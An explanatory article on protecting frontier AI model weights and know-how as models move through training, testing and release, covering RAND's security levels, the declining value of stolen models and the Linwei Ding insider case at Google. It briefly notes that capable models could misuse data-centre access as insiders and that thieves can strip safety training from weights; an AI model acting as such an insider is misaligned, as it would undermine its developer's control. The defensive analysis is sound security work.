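# Security at transition points in the frontier model lifecycle

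## The stages of a frontier model's life and what changes between them

A frontier AI model is one whose abilities match or exceed those of the most capable models of its time. Its developer trains it in a data centre, saves copies along the way, tests it, lets outsiders probe it, sells access to it and sometimes hands the model itself to another company. Each of these steps involves a transition, which is a moment when the model's location, holder, set of users or set of active safeguards changes. Security at transition points means protecting the model during these changes. It draws on ordinary computer security, the vetting and supervision of staff, and the rules that developers and governments have written for advanced AI. It is an open question whether transitions deserve more protection than the long periods between them.

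### Weights and checkpoints

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units joined by connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one such connection. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The result is a very long list of numbers that determine how the model behaves.

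According to a report on protecting weights from theft by the US research organisation RAND (2024), someone with a copy of a model's weights needs only chips and knowledge of the model's architecture (the layout into which the weights fit) to run it. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated that running a frontier model costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word), while the reported cost of training GPT-4 was $78 million.

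The list of weights is long, but it fits on a single large hard drive. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a model with about 379 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the finished file is 758 gigabytes.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. *LayerCheck* (Sun, 2026) describes checkpointing as periodically storing the model's state so that training can recover from a fault. Meta reported 419 failures while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that if engineers saved a checkpoint every half hour, they would have to repeat an average of 4,096 chip-hours of work after each failure.

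Developers also have reasons to keep old checkpoints after they are no longer needed for recovering from a crash. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that Nvidia saved a checkpoint roughly every 25 billion tokens of training text and made its final base model by averaging about twenty of them, from a stretch of 500 billion tokens. The K2 Team published all 68 checkpoints from its largest K2-Horizon model. A developer that keeps its models private would have to guard a similar number.

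### One model, seven stages

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron. Both are fictional, and real developers differ in the details, but the steps are typical.

| Stage | New copies | Where they sit | Who can reach the model | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Regular checkpoints | Training cluster and its storage | Training and infrastructure engineers | Access controls on the cluster; none in the model |
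| Post-training | More checkpoints, specialist versions, constantly refreshed running copies | Training cluster and a second pool of chips | The same engineers, plus post-training researchers | Access controls; refusals still forming |
| Internal testing | Candidate versions, some with weakened refusals | The company's internal servers | Test teams, later wider staff | Monitoring of staff use; refusals or filters off in some tests |
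| Outside testing | Often none outside the company | The company's servers, behind a remote interface | Contractors, research groups, government institutes | Depends on the test |
| Limited release | Production copies | The company's or a cloud partner's data centres | A few chosen customers | Refusals and monitoring; some filters off for trusted users |
| General release | Many identical production copies, some compressed | Many data centres, some rented | Anyone with an account | The full public set |
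| Hosting or fine-tuning by others | Copies or altered versions under another organisation's control | The host's or customer's machines | The host's staff and customers | Refusals that survive fine-tuning; filters only if the host runs them |

In pretraining, Heron learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Some developers rent their chips instead of owning them, so a second company may have physical custody of the hardware from the first day. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably refuse dangerous requests, so its protection has to come almost entirely from controls outside the model.

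Post-training turns the base model into a usable one and teaches it what to refuse. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training shifts the weights towards what succeeded. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialist models this way in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one, and then refined it. The whole process took 13.3 days.

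Copying the weights becomes routine at this point. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one pool of chips that trains the model and another that runs it to generate attempts. After every two training steps, the system sends fresh weights to every chip in the second pool. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports completing such an update in 1.3 seconds for a model with a trillion weights, from 256 training chips to 128 others. A manager couldn't approve each copy by hand without halting the training, so approval has to apply to the channel between the pools.

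Heron's developer next picks a promising checkpoint and tests it. The model's safeguards are of two kinds. Learned refusals are part of the weights, so every copy includes them. Filters, monitoring and standing instructions run outside the model, so copying the weights does not copy them. Anthropic found that safety instructions on the claude.ai website improved Claude Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, a benefit that a copy of the weights alone would lack. Testers often want to remove these external safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran its benchmark safety evaluations without system-level safeguards to measure the model's underlying behaviour. Some tests go further and use a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests.

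Employees may start using Heron for their own work before any customer sees it. At this stage, OpenAI encrypted GPT-6 Astra's checkpoints, required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, and initially restricted access before offering it more widely to staff as a coding agent.

Outside testing brings in people the developer does not employ. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations on early checkpoints since GPT-4. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts testers' access by depth. Black-box testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box testers also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word. White-box testers can examine the model's internal workings in full and fine-tune it. Most of this testing can be done without the weights leaving the developer's machines,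 since testers can work through an API, an interface that passes requests to a model running there. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen cautions that the tested checkpoint can differ meaningfully from the released one.

In a limited release, a few chosen customers get the model first. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access* (June 2026). General release then opens the model to anyone with an account, though the stages can overlap. For example, OpenAI planned to keep reserving GPT-5.6's most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for trusted defenders after the public launch. Serving many users requires many running copies, and developers often compress some of them by storing each weight with fewer bits. Using four bits instead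 of sixteen shrinks a 758-gigabyte file to roughly a quarter of its size, which makes it easier for both the developer and a thief to move.

Finally, another organisation may host Heron or fine-tune it, which means training it further for that organisation's own purpose. The developer can still monitor how people use Heron if it stays on the developer's servers, but loses much of that ability if the weights go to the customer or to the public as an open-weight release. The US telecommunications agency NTIA counted this reduced ability to monitor use and misuse among the drawbacks of making weights widely available.

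### Theft, tampering and unauthorised use

Three things can go wrong on this path: theft, tampering and unauthorised use. In theft, someone takes a copy of the model. An engineer about to join a competitor might take a Heron checkpoint, and the loss may go unnoticed because the developer still has its own copy. In tampering, someone alters the model. A contractor might slip false examples into the post-training data, which makes Heron give bad advice on one subject. In unauthorised use, someone runs the model without holding a copy. An outside tester's account might stay open after the contract ends, and the tester might use the helpful-only version for private purposes.

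RAND limited its study to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and acknowledged the model's integrity and the misuse of legitimate interfaces as separate problems. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also name both sabotage and theft in *AI Security Priorities*, where they call for a national strategy to deter attacks on AI assets. A defence against one of these harms may do nothing about another. For example, encrypting Heron's stored checkpoints makes them harder to steal but does not prevent misuse of the tester's open account.

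The harms also differ in how reversible they are. A developer can close an account, and it can restore a clean checkpoint after tampering if someone notices the tampering and the checkpoint really is clean, but it cannot recall stolen weights. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, falls between theft and unauthorised use because it transfers some of the stronger model's ability without taking any files.

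Attacks enter the account that follows only through their outcome and the control that failed. Methods stay out of it.

### Why a transition might be riskier than a steady state

A transition can happen without any change to the weights. Anthropic released the same model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has relevant safeguards lifted. Assigning a customer to the wrong version would be a security failure even if no files moved.

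Constant movement, however, can be a steady state. Poolside's updates every two training steps are better understood as routine operation, and the transition came when engineers first connected the two pools of chips. Most security planning is organized by location. RAND, for example, considered five environments (training, research, internal deployment, a public API and a customer's own premises). Its recommended measures include encrypting weights in transit, but planning by location makes it easy to overlook a change of users or safeguards within one environment.

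There are four reasons to suspect that transitions are more dangerous than the periods between them. These are hypotheses to test against the evidence from each stage.

**Custody changes.** When Heron moves to an outside host, two organisations must guard it instead of one. RAND pointed out that a thief can still get the weights from a less secure extra copy, however good the security is elsewhere. A move can also improve security. RAND observed that organisations gain a variety of protections just by using modern cloud providers, and a small developer's host may protect the model better than the developer did. If custody is the problem, more breaches should occur at recipients and in leftover copies than on the developer's main cluster.

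**More people gain access.** Each time access widens, more people could misuse it or lose control of an account. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Distinguishing between kinds of access resolves part of this disagreement. A thousand users who can only send requests probably pose less risk of theft, but more risk of unauthorised use, than ten engineers who can read the weights file.

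**Developers suspend or rebuild controls.** They remove some safeguards for testing, and a model moved to a new system needs new access lists, filters and monitoring. Mistakes are likely while these controls are new, because nobody yet knows what normal activity looks like on that system. But rebuilding can leave a model safer than before. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring, and resumed smaller-scale work under stricter rules. The hypothesis is most plausible where work continues during the change.

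A tight schedule gives people a motive to grant broad access now and restrict it later. Poolside took its smaller Laguna model from the start of training to release in five weeks. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although some evaluations of other models have lasted more than 20 business days. These figures only establish that schedules can be short. Showing that deadlines weaken security would require cases in which staff knew that a control was weak and went ahead to meet a date.

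*CloakLM* (2026) gives an argument for the opposite view, that the long steady state after release is itself a high-risk phase. Training tends to run on purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, whereas a deployed model runs on rented and shared machines in many places, and its weights stay unchanged across millions of requests.

Both views could be right, because risk per day and total risk are different quantities. Suppose Heron spends one week in outside testing and then a year in public service. Each day of testing would have to be about 52 times as risky as a day of public service for the two periods to have the same total risk.

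## How attackers and defences are graded, and what a thief gains at each stage

Defences that stop an amateur may do little against an intelligence service, so how much protection a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024, RAND graded attackers and defences on matching five-step scales. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. Some companies now refer to the RAND scale in their safety policies.

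### Five grades of attacker and defence

Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) describes what an attacker can bring to one operation, such as people, time, money, skill and existing access. A system at a given security level (SL1 to SL5) can probably stop an attacker at the OC level with the same number. Security levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also has every measure listed for SL1 to SL3.

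| Step | Attackers (OC) | Resources for one operation | Main measures added (SL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access lists and logs; multifactor authentication; basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; managed encryption keys; monitoring of copies; outside security reviews |
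| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access | Central storage; interfaces that resist copying; approval by more than one person; an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; confidential computing |
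| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervised access for everyone; very few trusted suppliers |

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator during processing. A hardware limit on output is one form of egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a defender at these levels must assume a good attacker will get through some layers.

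The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5, so a lab at SL4 is not most of the way to SL5.

OC3 is an odd mixture because it includes both crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, who have far less money but may already be able to open the weights file. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though some of the measures differ. The SL2 list does not cover insiders, and RAND counted them among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

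To decide which measures belonged where, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways someone could get closer to the weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks, nontrivial access to data or networks, unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. RAND kept a vector on the list if it found evidence that the vector had been used, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that never became public.

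The experts then judged how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, against a company with only ordinary security. A defence against a vector generally went into the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on it. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them. The categories are also independent routes to the same file, so excellent network security does not make up for weak physical security.

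Each score describes a single operation, so it understates the threat from an attacker who can keep trying. If an operation has a 5% chance of success, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year at the OC4 level, although these would be spread over many targets.

The upper end of the scale is much less certain than the lower end. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. On SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from believing that the SL3 measures were enough against everyone to believing that nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 attacker. They also disagreed about egress limits, which some considered extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Confidential computing had overwhelming support as the next step,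 though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

A company can lose its lead without losing any weights if others learn its algorithmic insights. These are the techniques and know-how behind a model, such as a new architecture, a better way to clean training data or a cheaper way to run the finished system. In July 2026 RAND extended its framework to cover them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six of the vectors are specific to know-how, including risks from former employees and from people who draw out information in conversation.

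Size is one reason for the difference. A thief has to move a weights file as large as K2-Horizon's 758 gigabytes over a network or on a storage device, and either gives the defender something to detect. But an insight may fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

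Weights and training methods also differ in where they are kept. A company at SL2 can keep weights off every laptop, which removes a whole class of risks. But researchers have to know the training methods they use, and those methods probably also appear in code, design documents, slides and chat messages. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on protecting AI companies' internal models, notes that a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. AI coding assistants with broad access add a newer problem because they can show one team's secrets to a member of another.

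Many people also need the know-how for their work. Staff can use a model through an interface that never exposes its weights, but an engineer who implements a training method generally has to understand it. The experts rated several attack vectors as feasible even for amateurs, mainly because these vectors depend on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords or careless conversation.

The insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) match the same five grades of attacker. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. ISL1 adds little to the measures that protect weights. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 brings formal compartments, sensitivity labels and a ban on personal devices for AI research. ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically, requires two people for access to the most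 sensitive insights, and restricts foreign travel and remote work. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments, all work happens at approved sites, and staff may have to live there.

These upper levels would be hard on a research company, because much of AI research combines ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were burdensome and that weak ones would fail against states, but they disagreed about whether protecting the insights justified the burden. Specialists from ordinary cybersecurity also doubted the value of some physical measures, such as soundproofed rooms, which former intelligence staff mostly considered essential. A company can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, which would make sense if the company expected attackers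 to target the weights.

### Where the labs stand

Public estimates of the labs' current security level are informed guesses. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) put most frontier labs at the end of SL2 and on their way to a solid SL3, and said that a few might have some SL4 measures and that some were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works on designs for the highest level, and so has better contacts than most outsiders but also a professional interest in the gap between the labs' current security and SL5.

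*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* places OpenAI slightly above SL2. It finds Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 entirely credible, but considers xAI's claim to be secure against motivated non-state attackers very implausible. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most labs at SL2 to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after April 2026, gives the highest ratings, with frontier companies in general at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with at least one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with a partial version of another. Anthropic limits outgoing data at the network level, whereas SL4 calls for a hardware limit.

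These estimates suggest progress of up to one level between 2025 and 2026, but the evidence is thin. None of them is an audit, and different people made them, so part of the apparent progress may come from a more lenient judge. The SL3 estimate also fits poorly with two incidents that the same essay treats as signs of a low baseline. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic revealed information about an unreleased model, and the company later accidentally exposed one product's source code.

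Both could be true, since RAND defined its levels for systems and the estimates describe whole companies. A lab might protect its main training cluster at SL3 but a copy of the model on a test server only at SL1, so a company-wide average is a poor measure of the risk at a particular transition.

### The public record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) reported no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had written in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The statements are compatible if theft means a break-in and a leak can start with someone who already had a copy. The distinction helps developers choose defences, but they cannot get the weights back in either case.

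The finding needs qualifying after November 2026. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reported that the US start-up Fireworks AI had confirmed unauthorised access to some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. The company had begun notifying customers on 7 October, after it discovered misuse of internal credentials, and at that point it had detected no access to their models or datasets. On 24 October a further intrusion reached its development machines, following a security incident at an outside cloud provider. Controls therefore failed at both the company and a supplier.

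This is a confirmed case of intruders reaching weights, but the report does not identify the models, and an incomplete set of weights may be useless. The finding still holds in a narrower form, since no frontier developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a complete model by early December 2026.

A clean public record is weak evidence that nothing has happened. RAND noted that most advanced attackers stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security experts added that the great majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A developer that discovers a theft may also prefer to keep quiet. The record is more informative about criminals than about states, because criminals tend to sell, publish or ransom what they take, while states gain more by staying unnoticed.

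### What each kind of theft is worth

Four thieves steal from the developer of Heron, a fictional model. The first takes a checkpoint from early in pretraining, the second takes the finished model before release, the third takes it after release, and the fourth learns how the company built it but gets no weights.

The early checkpoint is probably the least useful to a thief. RAND's main argument for guarding weights is that a single file holds the result of costly investment in chips, data and research, and an early checkpoint reflects only a small part of that investment. The thief would need the resources to finish the training, and theft is attractive to those who lack them. The file might still reveal the architecture. There seems to be no published numerical estimate of an early checkpoint's value.

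Checkpoints become more valuable to a thief as pretraining goes on. One from the last days has nearly all of the base model's knowledge and no reliable refusals. A capable thief could do the post-training alone, but without the developer's data and methods it would probably take longer than the K2 Team's 13.3 days or give a worse result.

The finished but unreleased Heron is the most valuable of the three sets of weights. It works immediately, nobody can buy anything equal to it, and defenders outside the company have had no chance to prepare for it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that such internal models need better protection than public ones. Companies keep versions without refusals for testing, versions with extra skill in fields such as cybersecurity, and versions that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Any of these could be more dangerous in a thief's hands than the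 released product. The essay proposes that internal models riskier than the company's best public model should be protected well enough to stop OC4 attackers.

That proposal reverses the intuition that a model needs the most security when the most people use it. Security needs depend on the damage a theft would do as well as its likelihood, and the damage is probably greatest before release, even though public use creates more opportunities for an attack.

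After release, anyone can pay to use Heron, and a rival can try distillation, so a thief gains less from a stolen copy than before. The thief still avoids fees, filters, monitoring and account bans. Thiergart pointed out that a thief can also remove the safety training from the weights. Someone who wants help with office work therefore gains little more than the price of a subscription, but someone whom the safeguards would have stopped gains a great deal. RAND observed that if the developer publishes the weights, guarding a particular copy no longer has any value.

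A thief who steals only know-how still needs chips, data and engineers to turn it into a model, so it is worth little to a criminal group except as something to sell. It may be worth more than any single model to a rival company or a state with its own data centres, which can apply it to every later generation of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's judgements of a model's answers. Someone who stole it before publication could have made every model they trained afterwards much more usable.

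By one estimate, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a threefold reduction each year. If a rival were a year behind in methods and caught up through theft, it could in principle match a model's performance with about a third of the computing it would otherwise need. In practice the saving would be smaller, because the estimate covers progress across the whole field, much of which was public anyway.

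### How a stolen model loses value

The advantage from a theft shrinks as other models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured how fast this happens by comparing the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates, using five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

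Suppose a certain amount of work at Heron's level costs 100 units on the day Heron goes on sale. If the trend continues, cheaper models will do the same work for 53 units after three months, 28 after six months, 15 after nine months, about 8 after a year and about 0.6 after two years. Stealing Heron to avoid paying for it would therefore save a great deal in the first month but almost nothing by the end of the second year.

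The thief's advantage may disappear sooner than these figures suggest, because running a stolen model takes chips and electricity. If the thief spends 20 units on the work, the theft saves 80 units at first. After about seven and a half months, the market price has also fallen to 20, so buying from a legitimate company would cost the thief no more. That point would come later if the thief's own costs also fell.

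The rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of five to ten times a year, which would leave 10 to 20 of the 100 units after one year instead of 8. It also cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold on two mathematics benchmarks, which would leave about 4 and 31 units. Single cases vary even more. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. The cost per question fell from about 30 cents with o3 in January 2025 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. This is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

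These are also prices for a fixed level of performance. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the analysis does not measure the average price of AI. Customers who always want the newest model may see no such fall. In the example, the decline starts only when Heron or an equal model goes on sale, because there is no market price before then. A thief who takes Heron three months earlier also has the model for the three months before the decline starts.

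The estimate does not measure how long a stolen model stays dangerous. A model that can help someone write malicious software today can still do so next year, whatever the price of a benchmark score. Price is also the wrong measure for a thief who wants to escape safeguards, since a cheaper commercial model may refuse the same requests. The alternative for that thief is an open model, which anyone can download and alter. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip a year or less behind the frontier. If that lag also held for dangerous skills, a stolen model's advantage over open models would last a criminal about a year. But Epoch AI measured the lag on general benchmarks, and a year is long enough to do serious harm.

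On these figures, Heron would be worth most to a thief from the end of post-training until a few months after release. That period includes internal testing, outside testing and limited release, when the developer is also giving new people access to the model and changing its safeguards. Old checkpoints of Heron would need less protection as time passed, unless they retained an unusual dangerous ability. Know-how, by contrast, can stay valuable for only weeks or for years, depending on how soon someone else discovers it or finds something better.

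### Can a model in daily use reach SL5?

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible. It also judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A model that customers use every day is part of such a system. The SL5 list would keep weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, and RAND called for more research on how to serve customers while meeting the other requirements. The objection is that SL5 describes how to protect stored weights, while companies earn money by serving models to customers.

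The people working on SL5 concede part of this. In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart listed whether a lab could keep serving a model at all under SL5 as an open research problem. The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, aims to give US labs the option of SL5 within three years. Its designers want to simplify the hardware and software that train and run the models, because a more complex system offers more places to attack and adding defences to today's data centres would make them more complex.

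Thiergart thinks copying government practice would not be enough. Official security clearances take too long, many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and there is no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States. The designs therefore need other controls to compensate for suppliers and employees whom the lab cannot fully vet. They also have to treat the AI models as possible insider threats, since a capable model with access to the data centre could misuse that access.

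RAND recommended developing a device that could protect the weights in daily use. It would resemble a hardware security module, a sealed unit that uses a secret key without releasing it, but would have an interface suited to running models. The weights could stay inside while the device accepted requests and returned only the answers. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among priorities in AI security, and confidential computing fourth. Such a module could stop an engineer or intruder from copying Heron, but it could not stop a customer from misusing the model.

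The reply is weak on timing. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development, while Thiergart thought the work had to be done in one or two. Thiergart's fallback argument was that even partial success would make attacks much more expensive. That is a reasonable case for starting, but it does not show that a lab can stop an attacker with a $1 billion budget.

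The reply is most convincing for the stages before release. A stored checkpoint doesn't need an internet connection, and a developer could probably run much of pretraining and some internal tests on an isolated network, though the work would be slower and less convenient. A public service, however, has to accept requests from strangers. SL5 may therefore become possible for unreleased models well before released ones. A developer that achieved it only in the early stages would have to lower its protection when it moved the weights to the machines that serve customers.

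## Staff access during training and the insider cases

An isolated network would keep outsiders away from Heron while it trains, but the people building it would still have access. An insider is an employee, contractor or partner who misuses access the company gave them. In the best-documented insider case in AI, a Google engineer copied confidential documents for almost a year. A more recent case, at OpenAI, is still before a court.

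### Why so many people can reach the work

Training a large model takes many teams. At Heron's developer, one team cleans the training text, another designs the architecture, a third writes the software that spreads the work over thousands of chips, and a fourth watches the run. The fourth team has to read and write checkpoints so it can restart the run after a fault. Researchers also load checkpoints to see whether an experiment is helping. If the run fails at night, the engineer on duty may not know whether the fault is in the data, the code or the chips, and will fix it fastest with access to all three.

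Code and documents usually spread further than checkpoints. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from November, draws on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code storage service, and Slack, a workplace chat service.

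A shared repository lets engineers reuse each other's work and check what depends on a common component when they change it. This repository was also so dense and complex that it may have deterred some attackers in the past. AI agents can now sift through that much material, so a permission that was fairly safe a few years ago may have become risky without anyone changing it.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain all of its code or critical details of its models, including the weights. One of the five people agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. The accounts are compatible, since the employees were describing most of the code and OpenAI was describing much of its most sensitive work. But the reply is more reassuring about weights than about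 know-how, which an engineer can pick up from the code.

### Compartments, access reviews, logs and offboarding

With compartments in place, the engineer who restarts Heron's training runs could have permission to load checkpoints on the cluster, but not to copy them elsewhere or read the post-training code. Suppose 200 people can open that code and only 40 work on it. A compartment would prevent the other 160, or anyone who stole their passwords, from copying it. The 40 could still copy or alter it. For the most sensitive actions, such as moving a checkpoint off the cluster, the developer can also require two-party authorisation, so that no one can carry them out alone.

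Compartments tend to weaken as people change teams. An engineer who moves from infrastructure to post-training will immediately ask for the permissions the new work requires, but has no reason to ask anyone to remove the old ones. In access reviews, held every few months, managers go through the list of permissions and cancel those that people no longer need.

Logs record who opened, copied or sent a file. They don't block these actions, but staff who know about them may be more careful. Their value depends on how soon a person or program reviews them and what action follows.

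During offboarding, a company closes a departing employee's accounts, collects their laptops and phones, and reminds them what they agreed to keep secret. These steps can come too late, because an employee who plans to steal something can finish before resigning. Good offboarding therefore includes a search of the person's activity over the previous months.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google had versions of all these controls when its engineer began copying files in 2022. It limited some sensitive information to employees whose duties related to it, and it monitored and logged some transfers of data out of its network. It combined badge times with login locations in a database that programs and analysts checked for suspicious patterns. It also automatically reduced the network access of employees travelling to China, North Korea or Iran. Staff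 had security training and signed contracts that forbade them to keep confidential documents after leaving.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre designs

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built from purchased graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The seven categories of trade secret in the case concern the hardware and software for training and running models, not model weights.

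Official counts of the material differ. The indictment refers to more than 1,000 files, while the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, the government put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. The smaller page count may cover only the documents that contained trade secrets.

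Ding was looking for work elsewhere during this time. By 13 June 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu was emailing him about a job as its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He never told Google about either company.

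Google first noticed Ding's activity in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. On 8 December he told a Google investigator that he had uploaded them as evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave the company. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. Later that month, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

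He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It only then suspended his network access, locked his laptop and searched his past activity. The search revealed the earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first one. Google also discovered that its badge records wrongly showed him at his US office on three days in December when he was in China.

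The evidence was therefore in Google's logs long before anyone acted on it. The clearest failure came on 8 December, when investigators knew of an unauthorised upload and had a signed promise but apparently did not search further back. The search that worked on 29 December would probably have worked three weeks earlier, before the last download. Access within Google may also have been wider than the work required. Ding's duties centred on software for graphics chips, but the files included detailed specifications of Google's own chips.

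A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on all 14 counts, seven of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence of this insufficient and threw out those seven counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Part of the problem was that the prosecution's evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the autumn of 2023, months after the main uploads had ended. Chhabria wrote that even this later evidence merely suggested that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

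The seven theft counts stand. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each count carried a maximum of ten years. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing. That month the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, an investment firm whose start-up programme had accepted Zhisuan. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant equity or bonds in any of the five.

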